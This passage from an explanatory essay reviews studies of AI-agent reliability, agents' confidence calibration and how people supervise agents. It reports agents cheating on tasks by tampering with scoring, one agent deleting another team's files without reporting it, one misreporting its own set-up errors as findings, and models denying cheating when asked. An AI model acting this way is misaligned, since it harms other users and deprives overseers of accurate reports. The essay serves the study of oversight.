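Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran the agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service representative and can change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

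Each agent attempted each task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the model's "temperature" to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its output. Any remaining variation came from sources users can't control, such as rounding differences and the load on the company's servers.

Over 24 months of releases, agents' accuracy rose substantially, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models, so agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They were better at repeating the same types of action than at repeating them in the same order.

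The agents handled broken tools and renamed fields well, but many did worse when requests were reworded, such as when a customer asked to "end my plan" rather than "cancel my subscription". The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ more. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation in how consistency is calculated. If an old model fails a task in all five runs and a new one succeeds in three, accuracy on that task rises from 0% to 60%, but consistency falls from 1 to 0.04. Progress on hard tasks can therefore lower the consistency score for a while, which may explain some of the lag between reliability and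 accuracy. The drop still matters to users, who knew not to give the old model that task but have to check the new one's work each time.

The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and relies on a language model to judge safety violations. The most recent models it tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer releases have since overtaken.

### The newest models

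Tests show that later models also sometimes fail at tasks they can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if the model succeeded consistently across repeated attempts and variants. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% on this stricter measure.

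All five had solved every family at least some of the time, so they had the ability but didn't use it consistently. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. These percentages don't give the failure rate on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. The exam also doesn't involve tools or multi-step tasks, which give an agent more chances to make errors but also more chances to notice and correct them.

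*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on its own employees' work in October 2026. The tasks included designing graphics and planning research. Graders used a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. The models did better on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

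A further round in November included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability.

Results can also depend on what counts as a task. ORGWorld, a benchmark of simulated nine-hour workdays, requires agents to handle changing responsibilities and follow an organisation's rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the other 16 models stayed below 20%. Success rates are much lower on real freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5, an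 earlier version, produced work at least as good as a paid professional's in 15.8% of projects. That was the highest rate so far, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the freelance benchmark was released.

None of these percentages measures how an agent behaves when it can't easily do the job properly. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case that resembles the developer's full disk. An agent told to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

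Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant. The cheating rates differ enormously:

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

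A company's name is a poor guide to how often its models cheat, since Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Even an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs, if each run were independent. These rates apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, and an agent may cheat more or less often in daily work.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less often than Fable 5.2 on Gray Swan's test but did worse on Epoch's office work, so neither is more reliable in every respect. A user who can check the quality of the work but not how the agent did it might reasonably prefer GPT-6.2 Astra. A user who keeps the agent away from anything valuable might prefer Fable 5.2.

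### Why there is no single right level of trust

Given the results above, no single level of trust would be correct for all AI agents, and even one agent may need different levels for different kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch's capability index by field. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. The differences are small, but they reverse the ranking for a developer.

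Differences between tasks can matter more. Suppose the developer gives her agent 90 routine bugs, of which it fixes 98%, and 10 unfamiliar problems, of which it solves 20%. Its overall success rate is

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.20 ≈ 0.90

If she expects 90% success on everything, her trust matches the agent's average success rate, but it is too low for the routine bugs and far too high for the rest. Under the earlier scoring (+1 for accepting a correct result, −10 for an incorrect one), accepting work raises her expected score only if its chance of being correct is above about 91%, so she would reject everything and score 0. If she accepted the routine fixes and rejected the others, she could expect about 70 points.

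She can only do this if she knows which tasks are routine for the agent, and they may differ from those that are routine for her. They can also change with the version of the model. Fable 5.1 met 65% of Epoch's requirements in October, and Fable 5.2 met 82% in November. If the two rounds are comparable, a user who had learned how far to trust Fable 5.1 would have had to learn again within weeks.

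How much people should rely on an agent also depends on supervision, such as whether a developer reads a patch before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues recommend holding agents to a higher standard of reliability the more they do without review.

### Can users rely on an agent's own confidence?

A user who doesn't know which tasks suit an agent could ask it how sure it is of its work. Rabanser and colleagues did this at the end of every task and compared the agents' confidence with the results.

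Their calibration metric groups tasks by stated confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each group. It then averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size, and subtracts the result from 1. Their discrimination metric is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent gave the success the higher confidence. Chance would produce a score of 0.5, whereas on the measure of people's discrimination it gives 0. The Brier metric combines calibration and discrimination. It scores success as 1 and failure as 0, averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, and subtracts that average from 1.

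Suppose two agents each get 70 of 100 tasks right. Agent A states 70% confidence on every task, while Agent B states 95% on all the tasks it gets right and 65% on all the ones it gets wrong.

| | Average confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Agent B | 86% | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

Agent B is overconfident, but its confidence is much more useful than Agent A's. A user who checked everything Agent B rated below 90% would catch all 30 failures without checking any successes. Agent A's confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show her which results to check.

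Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it didn't improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models. Agents' stated confidence is therefore closer on average to their actual success rate than it used to be, but on open-ended tasks it is no more useful for identifying failures. Calibration and discrimination both declined somewhat on GAIA's harder tasks.

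The combined Brier score can hide an agent's inability to tell its good work from its bad. An agent that gives its true average success rate as its confidence on every task scores 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.95 if it succeeds 95% of the time. The score can therefore rise just because the agent has become more accurate. Benchmark errors also distort these metrics. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty τ-bench tasks, the agents' calibration improved, because errors in the answer key had made some justified confidence look like overconfidence.

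An agent also can't express doubt about an error it hasn't detected. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them. According to Hong and colleagues, the agent had all the evidence of its mistake but misinterpreted it. Asking an agent whether it broke any rules is unreliable too. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute on cybersecurity tasks all cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

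A user could test how accurate an agent's confidence ratings are on her own work by recording each rating and checking the result. But a good agent rarely fails, so by the time she has recorded enough failures to judge the ratings, she may be using a new version.

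## In experiments, do people doubt agents when they should?

An agent that sometimes fails can still be safe to use if its user doubts the results that are wrong. Experiments can test whether users do this, because the researchers know which of the agent's plans and results are wrong. Participants have mostly reacted to errors they could see and missed errors that nothing pointed out.

### Plans that look right

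In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 online participants an agent for six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a TV repair, changing an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The tasks were simulated, so no real money moved. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, first wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as creating an alarm.

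The experiment had a two-by-two design. About half the participants could edit the plan, and the rest could not. Within each half, some people approved or corrected every action as the agent worked, while others let it run by itself. Each of the four groups had 60 to 64 people.

For every task, participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and later to whether they trusted its execution. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 and scored each answer about a plan as

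CTₚ = 1(trust = yes and plan quality = 5) + 1(trust = no and plan quality < 5)

where 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The score for execution, CTₑ, works in the same way, with a correct or incorrect result in place of the plan's quality. He and colleagues call these scores "calibrated trust", but they measure the share of right judgements, which depends on discrimination as well as calibration.

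The mean score was 0.50 for plans and 0.64 for execution. Involving people in planning or execution improved neither.

The average of 0.50 combines very different scores on flawed and good plans. In the two groups that could not edit plans, scores were between 0.03 and 0.21 on the three flawed plans and between 0.81 and 0.97 on the three good ones. These scores imply that participants in the two groups trusted about 87% of the flawed plans and about 87% of the good ones, so their discrimination between the two was roughly zero. Because three of the six plans were flawed, someone who trusted every plan would also score 0.50, as would someone who trusted none.

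However, a flawed plan did not always lead to a bad result. The table covers the group that took no part in either stage. The trust figures are derived from that group's scores.

| Task | Plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
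| Change alarm | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
| Plan trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

Participants who trusted the credit-card plan lost a point, although the agent usually completed the task. Those who trusted the Japan plan gained a point, although the agent nearly always then chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The flaw in the currency plan was easy to miss. One step contained two transactions, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped the other. The tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan would have looked sensible to anyone who forgot it. The score for plans therefore partly measures how well people had learned this agent's format. Even so, participants' trust was a poor guide to the outcome as well, since it stayed between 79% and 94% while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%.

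All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a small pilot study had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't separate the effects of risk and plan quality. Participants who saw more risk in a task generally trusted its plan less. If wariness about money had any effect, it should have helped them doubt the flawed plans.

Seeing the result did help. In the group with no involvement, 89% had trusted the currency plan, but only 52% trusted the result, which was always wrong. Across all groups and tasks, 52% of the results were correct, so someone who trusted every result would have scored 0.52 for execution. The actual mean was 0.64, which is only a little better.

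Involving people changed the results more than it changed how people judged them. When participants supervised execution on the Japan trip task, the share of correct results rose from about 5% to more than 20%. Editing plans fixed a few of the currency exchanges but damaged good plans. On the alarm task, 89% to 95% of results were correct when participants could not edit the plan, and 75% to 82% when they could. One participant said they mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine".

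### Whether expertise helps

Professionals might be harder to mislead than online volunteers. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 employees of a large technology company use the same coding agent on the same hiring assessment for data scientists. The group had five each of data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers. They had 30 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

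The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Participants were told that the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a stand-in for that information. Left to itself, the agent built the stand-in from the same information it then used to make predictions. Suppose it labels everyone who attends few meetings as a likely leaver, then uses the number of meetings to predict who will leave. The predictions will match the labels almost every time, but the model will have learned nothing about who actually leaves. In the researchers' trials, such models had a reported accuracy of 90% or more.

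Fifteen participants submitted work that included a trained model, and 11 of these models had the circular flaw. None of those 11 people noticed it, although four counted as experts based on their self-rated data-science skills. Only two participants, both data scientists, spotted the flaw or deliberately avoided it. Two people who submitted complete work had asked the agent to check itself, and both still missed the flaw.

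Ma and colleagues also rated how much of the decision-making each person kept. People who delegated more completed more of the task (involvement and completeness correlated at −0.59) but understood less of what they submitted (involvement and understanding correlated at 0.73). The paper also concludes that they were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Work by people who left the implementation to the agent scored 52% for validity, compared with 62% for people who steered it themselves. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, and the validity scores cover only 17 submissions.

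The eight experts differed from the 12 novices mainly in how well they understood their work:

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the submitted work | 51% | 22% |
| Validity | 59% | 50% |
| Completeness | about 15 points lower | about 15 points higher |

Even among the eight experts, three scored zero on understanding. One of them had handed the work to three more agents and ran out of time before he could review the result. Seven of the 12 novices kept less control than they had said they would, and none kept more.

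People who had reported more trust in AI beforehand were much more confident in the work they submitted (correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more complete or valid.

Ma and colleagues present these findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. All participants came from one company and did the same task. Only one expert had low trust in AI, so the study provides little evidence about the separate effects of expertise and trust. The time limit may have created some of the conflict between finishing and understanding, because real applicants had several days. Nobody received a sound version of the agent's work, so the study can't show whether people doubt bad work more than good work.

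### Checking without finding the error

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this by controlling whether the agent's work was correct. They gave six short programming tasks to each of 36 people who knew at least basic Python. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the last two, it had a "silent" defect but passed the checks. The researchers warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functions.

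Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where a defect remained, they still rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

The cause was not simply a failure to check. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

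| Stage | Tasks that reached it (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| A check related to what the task required | 40 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognition of the defect | 30 |
| A successful fix | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages. The largest drop came between the first two stages, because many of the checks were too general to find anything. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example again or telling the agent to "check" its code might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five tasks, people produced evidence of a defect like this and did not realise what it meant.

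Programming skill helped people fix the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so frequent use of agents doesn't seem to teach people how to check them.

Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round of three tasks. After learning how their solutions had performed, they fixed 51% in the second round. They checked about as often as before but chose better checks. Since everyone received the feedback, practice could also explain the improvement. Their confidence stayed about the same, so they got better at finding errors but not at knowing when they had missed one.

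The 39% figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, as the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The agent's code was also wrong in four of the six tasks, and people have less reason to check an agent's work when it is nearly always right.

### Trust after an error

People rely less on an AI when they can see its errors, but they don't always reduce their reliance enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong. Participants could then pay to use the tool on new diagrams, and they received $0.50 for each success.

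Participants stated the most they would pay to use the tool, and a computer drew a price at random. If their bid was at least as high as the price, they paid that price and used the tool. The bid determined whether they bought the tool but not how much they paid, so they had no reason to bid more or less than they thought it was worth. Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

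Participants bid less when the tool had made more errors, as they should, but their bids fell by only 6 cents. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, and wanted only to maximise her average winnings, would bid up to $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25 as errors increased, a fall of 20 cents. This comparison is rough, because success also depended on the instructions that participants wrote, and cautious people bid less than they expect to win. Still, participants seem to have adjusted their bids too little for the difference between a tool that fails one time in ten and one that fails half the time. Whether the errors had been on simple or complex diagrams also made no significant difference to their bids.

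A general loss of trust can lead to new mistakes. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports an experiment with a language-model assistant in which users with high trust had an over-reliance rate of 56% and users with low trust had an under-reliance rate of 65%. If an error lowers a user's trust without helping her see which results are wrong, she may start to reject good work instead of accepting bad work.

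People have to find out that an error occurred before their reliance can change. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with an assistant that was, depending on the group, always right, always wrong or right half the time. Without feedback, reliance did not respond to the assistant's quality. In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, and their reliance shifted within a few questions. The assistant that was always wrong persuaded 56% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question and 35% on the fourth. Over the same four questions, the rate for the assistant that was always right rose from 80% to 95%.

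A good record can make people more likely to accept an assistant's next error. In the third experiment, the assistant argued for the wrong answer to the last question, which the participant had already answered correctly and with great confidence. Among people who had received feedback, 67% gave up their correct answer if the assistant had been right until then, compared with 21% if it had always been wrong. The first group had learned that the assistant was reliable, but they could not tell when it stopped being so. The assistant only gave advice in a chat and took no actions that participants had to supervise, but users of agents face the same problem when a dependable agent makes its first serious mistake.

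Seeing an agent fail once may not make people more careful for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people. Participants caught about 40% of silent defects whether the visible failure came earlier or later, so the failures did not improve their checking overall.

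An AI does not necessarily gain trust by helping to correct a person's mistake. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a semester's courses with a human adviser. In some groups, the adviser overlooked an invalid course and an AI assistant helped to correct the mistake. Trust in the adviser fell, but trust in the AI did not rise. Participants may have given the AI little credit because they did not use it themselves.

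### What crowd workers with small bonuses can show

He and colleagues paid their participants £8.10 an hour, plus £0.05 for every high-quality plan and every correct result. Participants earned nothing for correctly judging whether to trust a plan, so a careless "yes" carried no penalty. The credit-card debt and broken television in the tasks weren't their own, either. If trust requires vulnerability, as Mayer and colleagues hold, these answers measured expectations more than trust. The bids in Anthis and colleagues' study are better evidence of reliance, because participants gave up money to use the tool, though only a few cents at a time.

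Experiments like these are good at comparing conditions. He and colleagues assigned people to the four groups at random, so low motivation should have affected every group about equally. If letting people edit plans had greatly improved their judgement, the experiment would probably have shown it. The experiment also shows that people with little at stake will accept a plausible plan without finding its flaws.

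The experiment can't show how often people would miss the same flaws with their own savings at risk. They would probably check more carefully. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said the tasks seemed to need less effort because they "felt low stakes". But experiments can also make people unusually suspicious. Another participant began to check more thoroughly after suspecting "a trap in the questions". In a study by He and colleagues, participants answered questions about trust, confidence and risk on every task, which reminded them that something could be wrong. People using an agent at work rarely get such reminders. The error rates in these experiments could therefore be higher or lower than in daily use.

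Low pay probably doesn't fully explain the missed errors, since the professionals in Ma and colleagues' study were paid $100 each and missed errors too. But no job or customer depended on the result, and they worked with the agent for only half an hour. People who use the same agent for months might learn which of its results to check, or they might stop checking. Rabanser and colleagues call for studies that follow users over time to see whether their trust approaches the agent's reliability.

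## How do people supervise agents in everyday work?

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, use it for an average of 20 hours a week, so they have plenty of time to form habits for supervising it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses the company's records to measure some of the ways people supervise its agent. When Anthropic collected the data, in late 2025 and early 2026, the agent asked permission for each action by default, but users could switch on automatic approval for everything. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 did it in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn starts when the agent begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns,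 and more experienced users in about 9%.

### Better-aimed supervision or complacency?

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. They no longer check every file the agent opens, so they can focus on noticing when it heads in the wrong direction. This account fits the most common reason for interrupting, which was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32% of interruptions).

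The same figures could also come from growing complacency. Approving requests is tedious, and after a few hundred sessions without a disaster a user may stop checking them. More interruptions don't rule this out, because users who turn on automatic approval can no longer stop the agent by refusing a request. Suppose that in 100 turns a new user refuses 8 requests and interrupts 5 times, while an experienced user refuses 1 and interrupts 9 times. The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often but stops the agent 10 times in total, compared with 13 for the new user. Some interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

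Anthropic mentions two more explanations. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input. Since automatic approval was off by default, some of the increase may also come from people turning on a setting they would have wanted from the start.

The experienced users are also an unusual group. The curves cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who gave up on the tool appear in the figures for new users but not in the later ones. Those who stayed may have been more willing from the start to let an agent run.

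Even without these complications, the records could not settle the question, because they don't show which turns the user should have interrupted. A researcher would need to take a sample of turns and get an independent judgement of whether the agent was going wrong in each. She could then measure discrimination in interruptions by comparing how often users stopped the agent when it was going wrong with how often they stopped it when it was doing fine. The difference should grow with experience if users get better at choosing when to interrupt, and shrink if they become complacent. Anthropic's researchers could not read the sessions themselves, for privacy reasons, and had Claude classify them.

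Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The agent seems to have needed less help, which is a good reason to intervene less. But as an agent improves, it becomes harder to tell whether its supervisors have become more skilful or just luckier.

People seem to supervise agents less on difficult work. Anthropic also examined individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. For the simplest tasks, 87% of actions showed some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, but longer tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong.

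### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The company sees the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve requests by reflex, but acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, the rate is weak evidence of reflexive approval. A perfectly attentive user who refused only harmful requests would still approve 99% of them if 99 in 100 were harmless.

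Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and two users each refuse 30. The first refuses all 10 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones that she doesn't want. The second refuses 30 at random, which stops 0.3 harmful requests on average. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but their discrimination (the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused) is 0.98 for the first user and, on average, zero for the second. A 97% approval rate is proof of overtrust only if more than 3% of requests deserve refusal, and Anthropic gives no figure for that share.

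The rate also leaves out actions that users let the agent take without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with requests turned off. Many of the rules were very broad. For example, permission to run any Python program allows almost anything, including deleting files. A user with such a rule may refuse a fair share of the requests she still sees without being asked about most of what the agent does.

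Users reject 39% of plans, so they don't agree to everything by reflex. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent will build, which users usually understand better than the options of a shell command. But users may reject a good plan because they prefer another approach, and we don't know how many of the 61% they accept are bad. Under experimental conditions, online volunteers trusted flawed plans about as often as good ones.

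Anthropic also reports that paid testers usually approved a clearly dangerous command when it was placed among ordinary requests. The company was promoting an alternative to manual approval, so it had an interest in that result.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Researchers can't tell from a log how closely someone read a request before approving it, but they can ask in a survey. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked the 203 developers in their survey how carefully they reviewed the agent's code and how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including running destructive commands and reading sensitive files.

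How carefully developers reviewed code did little to predict how carefully they reviewed actions. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. A difference of that size could easily be chance.

The 61% includes anyone who often approved even one of the seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share of developers ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Wu and colleagues note that a glance can be enough for a familiar, low-risk action, so these habits are not necessarily mistakes.

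Approval without close review is harder to explain away when it is more common among developers with reason to be cautious. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures can injure people, reported more approval without close review than others for six of the seven types of action. Developers who gave their agents more freedom did not compensate with closer review or more safeguards.

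One possible explanation is that these developers rely on watching instead. In the whole sample, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, which matches Anthropic's favourable interpretation of its own data. Wu and colleagues leave this as a hypothesis to be tested. Their figures on why people intervene suggest that watching may not replace the approval step. Developers stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%), while only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. Watching, as these people do it, seems better at keeping the task on track than at protecting the machine from damage. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have trouble finding a harmful action afterwards.

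Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without checking them. A diff gives people something specific to check, which the developer with the full disk didn't have.

Developers in the survey also reported how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, such as planning, testing and documentation. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. Agents are much more reliable at some kinds of work than at others, so if people matched supervision to reliability, we might expect the activity to matter more. The autonomy people give agents may depend heavily on personal habit. This conclusion is tentative because the remaining 70% of the variation includes measurement error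 and differences in how individual developers treat each activity.

All of this is self-reported. The researchers discarded about two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many because they were completed suspiciously fast, and the survey could not include anyone who had stopped using agents.

### Shortcuts for judging finished work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started work. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, argued with it over the plan and cut large tasks into pieces small enough to test.

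Once the agent was running, they rarely watched it. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted, and the others skimmed it. Anthropic, by contrast, describes active monitoring. The difference may be due to the small tasks, which the agent often finished before there was much to watch.

The developers mainly checked the agent's work afterwards, using four shortcuts. They took the agent's plan as a record of what it had done. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and outputs, assuming they would notice anything seriously wrong. And they tended to assume the agent was right in areas they didn't know.

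Each shortcut fails in a predictable way. An agent can depart from a good plan, as the laboratory agent did when it booked the trip to Japan. Tests miss whatever their author didn't think of, and the agent may have written them. Skimming catches obvious errors, but 51% of Wu and colleagues' developers found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. The last shortcut is the most worrying because it makes people trust an agent most where they are least able to catch its mistakes. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

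Another person gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. But if they tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from similar data, both could be wrong nearly 10% of the time, and their agreement would add almost no assurance beyond one agent's answer.

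Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That view is reasonable, since 69% of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents produce. The developers in the interviews also varied their effort with the stakes. One was content to let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system. A shortcut that sometimes lets a bug into a prototype may be reasonable. We can't tell from the interviews how often the shortcuts let errors through, since nobody checked the developers' work against a known answer.

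### When somebody else's agent wrote the code

Many software teams require a second person to review a change before it becomes part of the program. The author submits the change as a "pull request", and the reviewer approves it, asks for more or blocks it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written mainly by people and about those written mainly by AI.

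Of the reviewers, 64.9% said they initially trusted AI-written requests less than human-written ones, 24.3% trusted them the same amount, and 10.9% trusted them more. 61.1% said they wanted more evidence before approving an AI's work.

| Reviewers' answers | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Would approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
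| Would approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If a doubt remains, approve and record it | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| If a doubt remains, block until somebody resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |

The reviewers' answers about tests are nearly the opposite of the Microsoft developers' second shortcut, perhaps because a developer who has planned the tests with her own agent knows what they cover, whereas a reviewer receives code and tests together and may suspect that the same AI produced both. Some reviewers complained about superficial AI-generated tests. Among those who found AI-written requests harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, and 29.7% mentioned the lack of an accountable author who could explain the code or answer questions. More of them said their trust was influenced by the expertise of the person who prompted the AI (57.5%)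 than by the reputation of the tool (32.3%).

These findings don't establish that reviewers are good at catching an AI's errors. The survey contained no actual code to judge, and blocking more requests holds up good code as well as bad. Rahman, Alam and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept changes labelled as written by a person or by an AI. The label had no detectable effect, but people accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. Reviewers who hold AI to a higher standard may also not apply it when they are busy. Rahman, Alam and colleagues also cite studies of public projects in which many agent-written pull requests received no human review.

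### Feeling faster and being faster

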